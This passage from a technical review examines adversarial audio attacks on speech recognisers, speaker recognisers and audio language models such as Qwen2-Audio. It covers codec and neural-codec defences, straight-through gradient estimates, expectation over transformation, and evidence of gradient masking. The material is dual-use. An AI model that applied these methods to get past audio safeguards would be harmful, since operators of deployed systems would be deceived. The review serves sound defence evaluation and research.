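Subramanian and colleagues also compare two untargeted attacks of almost equal loudness. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, and the networks gave its wrong labels an average probability of 0.35, compared with 0.71 for Carlini and Wagner's method for classifiers. After white noise was added at 40 decibels, 16% of the DeepFool attacks still worked, compared with 44% of the Carlini and Wagner attacks. They do not break the MP3 results down this way, but the comparison supports the idea that the margin matters separately from the loudness.

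### How much attack strength explains

The table below compares the studies. For speech, the last column shows the share of the attack's added word errors that disappeared after compression, calculated from the published rates. For sound events, it shows the share of clips misclassified because of the attack that were correctly labeled again after compression.

| Study | Attack | SNR of the perturbation | Codec and bitrate | Damage undone |
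|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Targeted, smallest working perturbation | Not given | AMR, bitrate not given | 68% |
| | | | MP3, bitrate not given | 55% |
| Andronic and colleagues | Untargeted, one step | Mostly below 0 dB | MP3, 24 kbps | 10% |
| Hossen and Hei | Untargeted, many steps | 15.9 dB | MP3, bitrate not given | 12% |
| | | | Speex, Opus and AAC, bitrates not given | 5–7% |
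| Subramanian and colleagues | Targeted and untargeted, small perturbations | 50–56 dB | MP3, 48 kbps | 50% |
| | | | MP3, 128 kbps | 16% |
| | | | MP3, 320 kbps | 8% |

Compression undid half or more of the damage only where the attacker had looked for a small perturbation. The closest comparison is between Andronic's speech at 24 kbps and the sound events at 48 kbps. The sound-event recordings had 32,000 samples a second, so for mono audio both settings give MP3 1.5 bits per sample. MP3 undid 10% of the damage in the speech test, where the perturbation was louder than the speech, and 50% in the sound-event test, where it was almost imperceptible. Compression was expected to undo more of the damage from a weaker perturbation, and it did, but the tasks and networks also differed, so strength may not fully explain the gap.

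A perturbation's strength depends on more than its loudness. Hossen and Hei's perturbations were far quieter than those of Andronic and colleagues, yet they withstood MP3 about equally well. Hossen and Hei also tried a single-step attack on DeepSpeech, which produced a word error rate of 63%. At the same bound, their many-step search produced 112% with a slightly quieter perturbation. A longer search finds changes that do more damage for their size, and more of that damage can remain after rounding.

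Perturbation strength cannot explain differences within a study, because the perturbations were the same. Bitrate alone caused the decline from 50% to 8% for sound events. Google's worse results after MP3 come from how its recogniser handles compressed speech. The gap between AMR and MP3 must come from the codecs or their settings, but it is impossible to tell which without the bitrates.

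## Attacks computed through the codec

An attacker who expects a codec can include it in the search for a perturbation, so that each step lowers the loss for the decoded clip that the model receives. This requires a gradient through the codec, but rounding does not provide a useful one.

### Why rounding stops the search

Gradient descent depends on how the loss changes when a sample changes slightly. A quantiser maps every input between two boundaries to the same level, so its derivative there is zero. At a boundary, the output jumps and the derivative does not exist. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of the derivatives of each step, so a zero at the quantiser makes the whole gradient zero, and gradient descent leaves the audio unchanged.

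Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe a way round this for image classifiers. The attacker runs the real preprocessing forwards, but computes the gradient as if a similar, smooth function had taken its place. If the preprocessing returns roughly what it receives, the simplest stand-in is a function that changes nothing. This is the straight-through estimate, which Roh and colleagues apply to Opus. In plain notation it is

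C(x) = x + stop-gradient(codec(x) − x).

The attacker can write the codec step as x + stop-gradient(C(x) − x), where x is the clip before compression and C(x) is the decoded clip. When the attacker computes the output, the two x's cancel, leaving C(x). In the gradient calculation, stop-gradient makes the bracket count as a constant, so the derivative of the whole expression with respect to x is 1. The attacker therefore takes the model's gradient at the decoded clip and applies it to the clip before compression.

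Suppose a quantiser has a step size of 1, a coefficient starts at 0.05, and the loss falls when the decoded value rises. The true gradient is zero, so the coefficient stays at 0.05. With the straight-through estimate, five moves of 0.1 raise the coefficient to 0.55, which is past the boundary at 0.5, so the decoder returns 1 instead of 0. If the attacker can change the coefficient by at most 0.3, it stops at 0.35 and the decoder still returns 0.

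The estimated derivative of 1 is wrong for any single coefficient, but it is right on average when the carrier's coefficients are spread evenly over the quantisation steps, because the average output then rises by as much as the input. In a band where nearly all coefficients lie near the middle of the dead zone, the average output hardly changes when the input changes, but the estimate is still 1. The search then uses part of its permitted perturbation on changes that the codec removes.

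Athalye and colleagues found that slightly inaccurate gradients still lead to adversarial examples, although the search often needs more steps. The forward pass has to use the real preprocessing. When they replaced it with an approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective or failed completely.

### Averaging over conditions the attacker cannot predict

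A perturbation computed through one codec setting may fail at another, because the quantisation boundaries move. Expectation over transformation addresses this by minimising the average loss over many conditions:

minimise E[L(t(x + δ))] over the permitted δ,

where t is a randomly chosen transformation, such as compression at one of several bitrates. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from a few random draws at each step.

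Against a random defence, expectation over transformation averages out the randomness. Athalye and colleagues used it against a defence that resized and padded each image at random. The defence's designers had said that an attack accounting for all the random choices was computationally impossible. Their own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and expectation over transformation reduced this to zero.

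An ordinary codec at a fixed setting is not random, so an attacker who knows the setting has no randomness to average over. The second purpose of averaging is to cover the attacker's uncertainty about the setting. Roh and colleagues did not assume a known bitrate, so they drew one of five Opus bitrates between 16 and 128 kbps for each codec step. This takes a fifth as many codec runs as compressing the clip at all five bitrates every time. The perturbation has to work across the whole range, which is harder than surviving one known setting.

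### The precedent of JPEG

Researchers had already studied compression as a defense against adversarial images. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) reported that JPEG often reversed small single-step gradient perturbations, but not larger ones, and concluded that JPEG could not protect a classifier by itself. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), however, argued that systematic use of JPEG could dramatically reduce the effects of attacks.

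Guo and colleagues then proposed five image transformations as defences, including JPEG, and could not break them with their own white-box attacks. Athalye and colleagues broke all five, using the straight-through estimate for JPEG. Their attack on the strongest defence, which had kept accuracy above 60% in the original tests, reduced accuracy to zero and made the classifier output their chosen label every time.

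JPEG's weakness depends on the quality setting. *Feature Distillation* (2018) tested JPEG against the same kind of attack. At a quality setting of 75, none of the attacked images kept their correct label, while at a setting of 10, 45% did. The heavier compression also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 78% to 61%. These figures don't show whether heavy JPEG removes the perturbation or only makes the straight-through estimate less accurate.

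### Speech that survives MP3

Carlini and Wagner applied the straight-through estimate to MP3 in their 2018 paper on DeepSpeech. They write that individual steps were probably wrong, but that the errors averaged out over many steps. DeepSpeech still transcribed the resulting clips as the chosen text after MP3 compression.

These perturbations were about 15 decibels louder than those that had to work only without compression, a factor of 10^(15/20), or 5.6, in amplitude. Adding 15 decibels to the earlier average of −31 puts the perturbation's peak at about −16 decibels, or roughly a sixth of the carrier's peak. Some of the perturbations made without regard to compression were that loud too, but most were much quieter.

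The result shows that targeted attacks can survive MP3, but not how reliably. Carlini and Wagner do not report the bitrate, number of clips or success rate for this test. They also do not say how much of the extra 15 decibels was needed because of MP3 itself and how much a better gradient would have avoided.

Das and colleagues dismissed adaptive attacks as too slow. Without a codec, Carlini and Wagner's attack took about an hour per clip on one graphics card, or a few minutes per clip when they ran ten together. Running a real codec at every step adds to that time. Athalye and colleagues argue that computing time doesn't measure security, so a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

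The MP3 result also contradicts Roh and colleagues' 2026 claim that no existing attack had been shown to be robust to codec compression. Their comparison of earlier work lists Carli​ni and Wagner's 2018 attack as never tested with a codec. A narrower claim may still hold, since the MP3 result concerns one codec and one speech recogniser, while Roh and colleagues attacked audio language models over a range of bitrates.

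Roh and colleagues also show that the straight-through estimate does not guarantee success. As a comparison for their main attack, they used the same estimate and random bitrates to search for ordinary waveform perturbations. These were loud but succeeded at most 26% of the time at any bitrate. The researchers conclude that changing the waveform directly is the wrong approach, because the perturbation spread into high frequencies that codecs discard. The estimate may be partly responsible, since it treats every frequency as if it passed through the codec equally well.

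### SpeakerGuard: codecs as defences for speaker recognition

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, made the broadest comparison. They built a test platform, SpeakerGuard, and used it to evaluate 22 transformations as defences. Seven were codecs: Opus, Speex, AMR, and both constant-bitrate and variable-bitrate AAC and MP3. Seven were simpler changes to the waveform, such as added noise, smoothing and filtering. The other eight were versions of a method they call feature compression, which groups similar short stretches of the recogniser's input features and replaces each group with its average.

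The main target was a speaker recogniser from Kaldi that identified which of ten enrolled people was speaking. It was correct on 99.8% of 1,000 unaltered clips. An attack succeeded if it made the recogniser output any wrong speaker.

Chen and colleagues first tested attackers who did not know about the defence. The table shows how often the recogniser still identified the right speaker under three of their attacks. The first, a version of Carlini and Wagner's method for classifiers, looks for the smallest perturbation that works. The second, FAKEBOB, is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from many queries and stops at its first success. The third, projected gradient descent, ran for ten steps and kept strengthening the perturbation within its bound even after succeeding.

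| Codec and setting | Unaltered speech | Smallest perturbation (SNR 53 dB) | FAKEBOB (SNR 31 dB) | Projected gradient descent (SNR 33 dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 6.5% | 19.8% | 0% |
| AMR, 6.6 kbps | 96.8% | 94.8% | 94.2% | 6.4% |
| Speex, 11 kbps | 93.8% | 88.1% | 87.9% | 7.2% |
| Opus, 8 kbps | 88.6% | 84.0% | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| AAC, constant 15 kbps | 92.7% | 83.6% | 76.4% | 2.8% |
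| MP3, constant 24 kbps | 96.4% | 87.6% | 71.1% | 0% |
| AAC, variable | 99.8% | 89.7% | 34.6% | 0% |
| MP3, variable | 99.6% | 87.4% | 32.0% | 0% |

Every codec restored most of the accuracy lost to the smallest perturbations, bringing it to between 84% and 95%. Against projected gradient descent, the best codec raised accuracy to 17% and MP3 didn't raise it, even though the attack didn't account for compression.

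The last two columns show that a louder perturbation does not necessarily survive better. FAKEBOB's perturbations were slightly louder than those from projected gradient descent, yet Opus restored 87.5% of the answers for FAKEBOB and 17.4% for projected gradient descent. FAKEBOB stops as soon as the recogniser makes a mistake, so it leaves little margin for the codec to remove.

Adding random noise at an SNR of 16 decibels worked much better than any codec. Accuracy was 77.8% against projected gradient descent and 89.2% on unaltered speech, where Opus did about as well. The codecs might have done better at other settings, because Chen and colleagues chose each setting by its results on unaltered speech and on a single-step attack, the weakest of the seven attacks they used.

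They also conclude that variable-bitrate codecs disturb perturbations less than constant-bitrate ones, but the amount of compression alone could explain this result. The constant-bitrate versions of AAC and MP3 ran at 15 and 24 kbps, while the variable-bitrate versions used quality settings that changed the sound far less and hardly affected accuracy on unaltered speech.

### The same codecs against attackers who know about them

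Chen and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. White-box attacks used the straight-through estimate for codecs and expectation over transformation for randomised defences. Black-box attacks sent every query through the defence.

The variable-bitrate codecs failed against the white-box attacks. Using the straight-through estimate in the attack that minimizes perturbation size lowered accuracy from 89.7% to about 20% with AAC and from 87.4% to about 28% with MP3. The perturbations became at most 4.1 decibels louder.

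For the constant-bitrate codecs, the straight-through estimate did not improve attacks with a fixed bound, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it fails to get past these codecs. The MP3 result is very weak evidence for that conclusion, because projected gradient descent had already reduced accuracy to zero without taking the codec into account.

The attack without a fixed bound survived constant-bitrate compression, but it needed louder perturbations. The SNR fell from 53 decibels to 34.7 for MP3 and 32.7 for AAC. Chen and colleagues note that the 18-decibel increase for MP3 is close to the 15 decibels Carlini and Wagner needed. Even so, the perturbation was still quiet at these bitrates, with less than a thousandth of the speech's power.

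The black-box results show the opposite pattern. When FAKEBOB sent its queries through the codec, the recogniser's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 23.1% for constant-bitrate AAC and from 71.1% to 54.2% for constant-bitrate MP3. Accuracy rose for the variable-bitrate versions, so the attack did worse when it included the codec. Chen and colleagues suggest that a changing bitrate makes the recogniser's responses too irregular for FAKEBOB to estimate a useful gradient.

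How the codecs rank therefore depends on how the attacker searches. Constant-bitrate codecs look stronger against the straight-through estimate and weaker against FAKEBOB. Each ranking is more likely to reflect mainly how well the attacker's gradient suits the codec than how much of a perturbation the codec removes. If the codecs differed only in how much they removed, the two attacks should rank them alike.

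### Why the straight-through estimate can point the wrong way

To explain the failures, Chen and colleagues measured how much each codec changed the waveform. The variable-bitrate codecs kept it close to the original, unlike the constant-bitrate ones. An estimate that assumes the codec changes nothing should therefore work better for variable-bitrate codecs.

They also noticed that the decoded clips did not line up in time with the originals, which they attribute to the unequal division of bits between parts of the recording. A simpler explanation is the delay that codecs add, since coarse rounding does not by itself shift a sound in time.

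A delay in the decoded clip would badly distort the straight-through estimate. If the clip is eight samples late, the gradient for decoded sample 108 belongs to original sample 100, but the estimate applies it to original sample 108. At 16,000 samples a second, eight samples is half a cycle of a 1 kHz tone, so the correction for that tone has the wrong sign, and a step meant to lower the loss raises it. Aligning the clips would fix this. An attack that failed because of the delay would not be evidence that the codec is a strong defense.

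Chen and colleagues suggest aligning the clips by stretching and compressing them in time, or finding a more accurate stand-in for the codec. They did neither, so their experiment does not show how much of the constant-bitrate codecs' apparent resistance would remain after either change.

### Combining a transformation with adversarial training

In adversarial training, a developer generates adversarial examples while training a model and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Chen and colleagues tested whether this works better when combined with a transformation. They used a neural network that identifies 251 speakers, because the Kaldi recogniser's training method does not allow adversarial training.

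Adversarial training alone raised accuracy against a 100-step attack from zero to 53.8%, while accuracy on unaltered speech fell from 99.1% to 95.7%. When combined with adversarial training, rounding the waveform's samples raised accuracy under attack to 64.1% and random noise raised it to 59.2%, but two smoothing filters and downsampling each lowered it to between 43% and 44%. Feature compression did best, with 85.5% under attack and 97.8% on unaltered speech.

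Most of the advantage of feature compression disappeared when Chen and colleagues strengthened the attack. Feature compression involves random choices, so the attacker has to average over them. With more random draws per step and smaller steps, the attack reduced the accuracy of feature compression combined with adversarial training to 60.6%, compared with 47.0% for adversarial training alone under its own strongest attack (both on a random selection of 1,000 clips). The combination still helped, and it multiplied the number of gradient calculations by 275. But the first result had overstated accuracy under attack by about 25 points, even though that attack was already adaptive.

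None of these combinations included a codec. Adversarial training through a codec needs the same gradients as an attack, and Chen and colleagues considered the straight-through estimate too inaccurate to train with. These experiments therefore did not test whether compression adds anything to an adversarially trained speaker recogniser.

### A robust codec or a poor gradient?

A defence masks gradients if it leaves the attacker without useful gradients. Adversarial clips may still exist in large numbers, but the attacker's search does not find them, so the defence looks stronger than it is. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness, all accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Using better gradients, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

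Several signs suggest that gradients are masked. An attack with many steps may do worse than one with a single step, or a black-box attack may do better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows more. Allowing a much larger perturbation may also fail to raise the success rate. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed eventually, so if it doesn't, the problem is in the search.

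In Chen and colleagues' test with cloned voices, knowing about the defence made the attacker worse off, which should not happen, since an attacker can always submit the clip they would have used anyway. The attacker used speech synthesis to imitate an enrolled speaker, and the adaptive version added a perturbation computed through the codec to make the imitation more convincing. Chen and colleagues compared this with an attack that distorts a real recording until people hear only noise but the recogniser still identifies the speaker. That attack needs no gradient because it tries increasing settings until the recogniser accepts the result. The table gives success rates for the version that reverses short stretches of sound.

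| Constant-bitrate codec | Distorted speech, unaware → aware of codec | Cloned voice, unaware → aware of codec |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 38.0% → 69.4% | 78.3% → 72.2% |
| Speex | 64.0% → 93.2% | 80.2% → 70.6% |
| AMR | 49.5% → 92.7% | 88.6% → 88.2% |
| AAC | 31.6% → 69.1% | 86.9% → 90.2% |
| MP3 | 23.3% → 68.0% | 88.5% → 90.9% |

Accounting for the codec greatly improved the gradient-free attack in every case. It improved the attack that uses the straight-through estimate by 2 to 3 points against AAC and MP3, but weakened it by up to 10 points against the others. An attacker would leave out a perturbation that made the cloned voice less convincing, so the lower figures for Opus and Speex reflect a poor search, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the lack of a usable gradient. The two attacks are too different to show how well a good gradient would have worked, but the first column shows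 that these codecs can lose much of their protection once an attacker accounts for them.

Research on images has gone further in separating the two explanations. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tried several gradients against the same compression defences, including the straight-through estimate and one from a neural network that they had trained to imitate the codec and used only for the gradient calculation. Their two most effective methods were using this network and calculating the gradient through the codec itself. At the smallest bound they tested, their best attack on JPEG reduced one classifier's accuracy to 5.2%.

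Some learned image codecs resisted these attacks better. Räber and colleagues compared versions of the same codec that differed in realism, meaning how closely the decoded images resemble natural ones. A realistic codec fills in plausible detail where it has discarded the original. For one codec, accuracy at the smallest bound was 16.3% with low realism and 34.5% with high realism. Räber and colleagues argue that masked gradients do not explain the difference, partly because it persisted against attacks designed for each codec.

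Their evidence is stronger than a single failed attack but isn't conclusive. Their attacks ran for ten steps unless otherwise stated, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. At four times the smallest bound, accuracy was only 8% with the more realistic version of that codec. The results also don't carry over to MP3 or Opus at ordinary settings, because those codecs mostly round the original sound and invent detail only in certain bands.

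For audio codecs, a failed straight-through attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The evidence would be stronger if the attacker had aligned the clips, tried a more accurate stand-in and confirmed that the attack succeeds with a large enough perturbation bound. A successful attack doesn't need these checks, so Carlini and Wagner's result shows that MP3 does not rule out targeted attacks, even if their gradient was inaccurate.

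### Perturbations that work only after compression

An adaptive attack has to fool the model only after the clip has been compressed and decoded. In principle, a perturbation could be harmless in the original file and become harmful when a codec rounds it. A service that checked uploads for attacks before compressing them could miss such a perturbation, because its model would receive the decoded version.

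The quantiser makes this possible. In the earlier example with 10,000 coefficients, an attacker who added 0.1 to only the 1,000 just below a boundary would shift the model's total by 100 before compression and by 1,000 after it. If the model's answer changes at a shift of 500, the attack works only after compression.

No one appears to have published an audio perturbation that succeeds after compression but fails without it. The adaptive searches by Carlini and Wagner and by Chen and colleagues require only that the attack succeed after compression, and neither group reports testing whether its clips failed when uncompressed. The straight-through estimate does not favour such clips, because it assumes that a change has the same effect before and after the codec.

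Two papers on images come close to showing an altered input that is harmless until a codec compresses it, but neither does. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), compressing an image makes a classifier easier to attack, but the attacker adds the perturbation after compression. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) concerns poisoned training data, in which an attacker plants a hidden pattern that later triggers a wrong answer. Compression can destroy such patterns, and the paper describes ways to preserve them or build them into the compressed data.

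An audio attack of this kind would probably be fragile, because it depends on predicting the quantisation boundaries exactly. It would have the best chance against a service that compresses every upload with the same encoder at the same setting.

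## Neural codecs as a filter in front of the model

A neural codec compresses audio, as MP3 and Opus do, but it learns its transform and rounding levels from recordings instead of having them set by hand. Its designers train two neural networks and a set of rounding tables together on many recordings. In listening tests, one of the first such codecs at 3 kbps outperformed Opus at 12 kbps. This makes neural codecs attractive as filters, because an operator can discard much more of the signal before the sound gets noticeably worse for ordinary users.

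### Encoder, latent and decoder

*SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs et al., 2021) describes an early neural codec whose design EnCodec and DAC follow closely. Its encoder is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along the waveform and shortens it in four stages, by factors of 2, 4, 5 and 8. Together these shorten it by a factor of 320, so 24,000 samples become 75 frames. Each frame is a list of numbers, and together the frames form the latent. A quantiser rounds the frames, and the decoder, which mirrors the encoder, turns them back into 24,000 samples.

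Part of the training loss measures how far the decoded sound is from the original. Another part falls when discriminators, networks trained to tell decoded recordings from real ones, misclassify the decoded ones. Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues (2023) introduced DAC in *High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN*. They measure the distance between spectrograms, which show the energy at each time and frequency, rather than between samples, so the decoded waveform can differ noticeably from the original and still have a low loss. The decoder holds 54 million of DAC's 76 million parameters.

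### Residual vector quantisation

MP3 rounds each coefficient separately, whereas a neural codec rounds a whole frame at once. It replaces the frame with the nearest entry in a learned list, called the codebook, and stores that entry's number. Zeghidour and colleagues explain that a single codebook would be too large. At 6 kbps and 75 frames a second, each frame gets 80 bits, and a codebook that used all of them would need 2⁸⁰ entries, about a million billion billion.

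Residual vector quantisation uses a series of small codebooks instead, each of which codes the error left by the one before:

r₁ = E(x), rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − Qₖ(rₖ).

Here E is the encoder and Qₖ(rₖ) is the entry in codebook k nearest to rₖ. The decoder receives the sum of the chosen entries. With eight codebooks of 1,024 entries, each entry's index takes 10 bits, so a frame still takes 80 bits and can have 2⁸⁰ values, but the codec stores only 8,192 entries.

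The number of codebooks in use, called the depth, sets the bitrate. Zeghidour and colleagues trained SoundStream with a random depth for each example so that one codec works at many bitrates. Kumar and colleagues found that, with their version of this training, the codebooks encode information in order of significance, each adding finer detail. An operator who uses the codec as a filter can adjust its strength by changing the depth.

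Codecs that use the same number of codebooks can have different bitrates. EnCodec produces 75 frames a second with 10 bits per codebook, so each codebook adds 0.75 kbps. Mimi produces only 12.5 frames a second and, according to *Llama-Mimi* (2025), has up to 32 codebooks of 2,048 entries. Each Mimi codebook takes 11 bits per frame and adds 0.14 kbps, so all 32 use 4.4 kbps, about as much as six of EnCodec's.

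Mimi's designers also trained its first codebook, unlike the others, to match WavLM, a speech model, so that it mainly captures linguistic content. *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (2026) describes this codebook as working in parallel with the residual chain, so the chain codes the latent itself rather than what the first codebook left over.

### An example with two codebooks

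Suppose each frame has only two numbers. The first codebook contains (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), and the second contains (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

The encoder turns a stretch of the carrier into frame A in the table, r₁ = (3.4, 0.9). The nearest entry in the first codebook is (4, 0), which leaves r₂ = (−0.6, 0.9). The entry nearest r₂ in the second codebook is (0, 1). With one codebook, the decoder receives (4, 0), which is 1.08 away from the original frame. With two, it receives (4, 1), which is 0.61 away. Frame B lies close to a boundary between entries in the first codebook.

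| Frame | Before quantisation | Remainder after first codebook | Decoder receives, one codebook | Decoder receives, two codebooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3.4, 0.9) | (−0.6, 0.9) | (4, 0) | (4, 1) |
| A, perturbed | (3.0, 0.7) | (−1.0, 0.7) | (4, 0) | (3, 0) |
| B | (2.1, 0.2) | (−1.9, 0.2) | (4, 0) | (3, 0) |
| B, perturbed | (1.9, 0.2) | (1.9, 0.2) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

In frame A, one codebook erases the perturbation, but two preserve it. The second codebook brings the decoded frame closer to the speech by distinguishing smaller differences, including the perturbation. The decoded change is 1.41, larger than the 0.45 perturbation, for the same reason that a scalar quantiser turns a small shift into a full step.

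Frame B shows the risk of using few codebooks. A shift of only 0.2 crosses a boundary of the first codebook, which moves the decoded frame by 4 if the codec uses one codebook and by 2 if it uses two. A codec with few codebooks erases most small perturbations, but those that cross a boundary change the decoded audio more than they would with a deeper codec. An attacker who ignores the codec crosses these boundaries only by chance, but one who can compute where they lie can aim for them.

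The example leaves out the encoder, which is nonlinear, unlike MP3's transform. The same perturbation can therefore shift the latent a long way when added to one carrier and hardly at all when added to another.

### Reasons to expect more than rounding

*Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* (2024) argues that a codec keeps essential information and that an imperceptible perturbation is redundant by design. This argument depends on the codec discarding what listeners can't hear. But the quantiser picks codebook entries by distance in latent space, so an inaudible change can still cross a boundary and select a different entry. The argument also doesn't cover the many perturbations that are audible.

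A better reason to expect neural codecs to filter out perturbations is that the decoder has learned to produce speech, music and everyday sounds, so it may turn unusual detail into something more ordinary. Räber and colleagues found that image codecs with realistic output were harder to attack, and neural audio codecs are also trained to sound realistic.

Watermarking research offers some evidence that preparing for a neural codec does not guarantee surviving it. *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* evaluated four watermarking methods based on neural networks and found neural compression the hardest distortion to survive, even for methods that had included it in training. However, watermark designers face a harder task than most attackers in one respect, because their method has to work on any recording, while an attacker can search for a perturbation that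 suits one clip and discard the failures.

### EnCodec against an attack on Qwen2-Audio

Sadasivan and colleagues tested EnCodec against their targeted attack on Qwen2-Audio. The attack's whole input is a few seconds of noise, computed to make the model output a chosen phrase. Without any processing, the attack succeeded in every setting they tried.

For the defence tests, they used a version of the attack designed to work over the air. During the search, they applied random time shifts, background noise and random spectral gaps, then played the result on a laptop and recorded it with a phone. The recording never worked without the spectral gaps, but worked every time when the search included all three changes. They then processed both the computed file and the phone recording before passing them to the model.

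| Treatment | Success, computed file | Success, phone recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling rate changed by 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 25–75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 1.5 to 12 kbps | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 24 kbps | 50% | 0% |

Sadasivan and colleagues call EnCodec the most effective of these defences, and it was the most consistent against the computed file. It partly failed only at 24 kbps, where it uses 32 codebooks instead of the 16 it uses at 12 kbps. This fits the codebook example, since only the 24 kbps setting preserved enough detail for the attack to partly work.

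However, the evidence is narrow. The test used the sound for one short phrase. Each percentage comes from ten answers the model generated with different random seeds, so 50% means five answers, not half of a set of attacks. For the phone recording, a 20% change in the sampling rate worked as well as EnCodec. The comparison did not include MP3 or Opus, so it does not show that a neural codec was necessary. It also does not report accuracy on ordinary speech after EnCodec, which an operator would need to choose a bitrate.

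The lack of a carrier also matters. EnCodec received only noise, which a codec can replace with similar-sounding noise with little loss of quality, as AAC does with noise substitution. A perturbation added to clear speech would give the quantiser a different input.

Sadasivan and colleagues did not adapt the attack to EnCodec, but they expected that an attacker who knew about the codec could overcome it, as they had overcome time shifts. Roh and colleagues later searched for perturbations within EnCodec's latent space.

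### Three neural codecs in front of two speech recognisers

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs*, tested neural codecs more broadly and also tried adaptive attacks. They placed EnCodec, DAC and Mimi in front of the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, another open speech recogniser, without retraining anything. The attacks on LibriSpeech recordings were white-box and untargeted, with a limit on the change to each sample. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, and a later revision reach different conclusions about adaptive attacks.

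The codecs lowered Whisper's word error rate when the attacker did not account for them. In the revision, the rate under attack was 38.5% without a codec, 9% to 11% with a neural codec, and about 19% with MP3 or Opus.

Prescott and colleagues also varied the number of codebooks from 2 to 32. With very few, the codec damaged the speech and the error rate was high even without an attack, while adding more let more of the perturbation through. The error rate was usually lowest with four to eight codebooks. That range corresponds to 3–6 kbps for EnCodec but only 0.55–1.1 kbps for Mimi, so bitrate alone does not determine the best setting. The two codecs use a similar number of bits per frame in that range, 40–80 for EnCodec and 44–88 for Mimi.

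To see how the attack reached the recogniser, they counted how many of the stored entry numbers changed when they added the perturbation. A larger share changed in later codebooks, as the example suggests, because once one codebook returns a different entry, every later one receives a different remainder. Across the settings, transcription errors tended to rise more when a larger share of the numbers changed, with rank correlations above 0.7 for every codec and recogniser. But errors stayed low until about 80% to 90% of the numbers had changed. Most changed numbers evidently concern detail that the recogniser does not need, and the count is a poor measure of harm below that range.

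### The first adaptive test

For the adaptive attack, Prescott and colleagues applied the straight-through estimate to the whole codec and averaged each gradient over several copies of the clip with slight random noise. The table shows the word error rates in the first version. The bounds are on a scale where full volume is 1. EnCodec and DAC used six codebooks, and Mimi used all 32.

| Codec | Whisper, unaware attacker, bound 0.01 | Whisper, adaptive attacker, bound 0.02 | wav2vec 2.0, unaware attacker, bound 0.01 | wav2vec 2.0, adaptive attacker, bound 0.02 |
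|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | – | 23.2% | – |
| MP3 | 29.5% | 107.5% | 23.3% | 30.1% |
| Opus | 40.5% | 55.1% | 38.8% | 47.0% |
| EnCodec | 39.0% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 18.8% |
| DAC | 26.9% | 16.1% | 10.8% | 14.2% |
| Mimi | 32.1% | 23.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% |

The first version concludes that neural codecs keep their advantage under adaptive attack. In the adaptive-attack columns, every neural codec outperforms MP3 and Opus, by a wide margin with Whisper.

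The Whisper figures, however, should have raised doubts about the attack. The adaptive attacker knew the codec and could change each sample by twice as much, yet caused fewer errors than the unaware attacker through every neural codec. With DAC, the error rate was 16.1%, compared with 26.9% for the unaware attacker's clips. As in Chen and colleagues' test with cloned voices, the attacker could have submitted those clips instead, so a sound estimate of Whisper's error rate behind DAC must be at least about 27% at this bound, and the lower figure shows that the search failed. The revision adds results at a bound of 0.01, where the gap is even wider, with an error rate of 8.7% for the adaptive attack through DAC.

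Prescott and colleagues tested the attack with different numbers of random copies, different noise levels and up to 500 steps instead of 100, and the error rate changed by less than 2%. Such tests can show whether a search has run long enough, but not whether the gradient points the wrong way, because extra steps in a useless direction don't improve the attack.

The comparison with MP3 and Opus has other weaknesses. The first version reports that all the codecs ran at about 4.5 kbps, but the revision lists MP3 at 8 kbps with the same error rates. The stated 4.5 kbps is also below the Opus standard's 6 kbps minimum. Both codecs damage speech badly at such rates. With wav2vec 2.0, the unaware attack caused more errors with Opus than without a codec. Some of the neural codecs' advantage may therefore come from preserving speech better rather than from removing more of the perturbation. The first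 version also states that neural codecs consistently beat MP3 against the unaware attack, but with Whisper only DAC did.

### Why the straight-through estimate suits MP3 better

A gradient estimate that treats the codec as changing nothing can still point in roughly the right direction for MP3, because MP3 rounds the waveform's own coefficients. Whisper's error rate behind MP3 did rise to 107.5%. A neural decoder generates a new waveform that only has to sound similar and have a similar spectrogram, so the gradient at a decoded sample may be a poor guide to how to change the corresponding input sample.

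Calculating gradients through a neural codec therefore requires a closer approximation of the codec, which the general method of Athalye and colleagues allows. One is easy to find because the encoder and decoder are differentiable networks, and only the choice of codebook entries blocks the gradient. Kumar and colleagues solved the same problem when training DAC by applying the straight-through estimate only to the codebook lookup and using ordinary gradients for the rest of the codec.

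### Smoothing the quantiser

In the revision, Prescott and colleagues added an attack that replaces the quantiser with a smooth approximation. The usual way to smooth a codebook lookup is to return a weighted average of all the entries, with more weight on those closer to the input:

Q̃(r) = Σ wⱼcⱼ, where wⱼ is proportional to exp(−‖r − cⱼ‖²/τ) and the weights sum to 1.

Here cⱼ is entry j and τ sets the amount of smoothing. As τ shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest entry, and the result approaches the real quantiser.

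The table shows how quickly the output appears to change with the input under each method, for a codebook with two entries, 0 and 1, and τ = 0.2.

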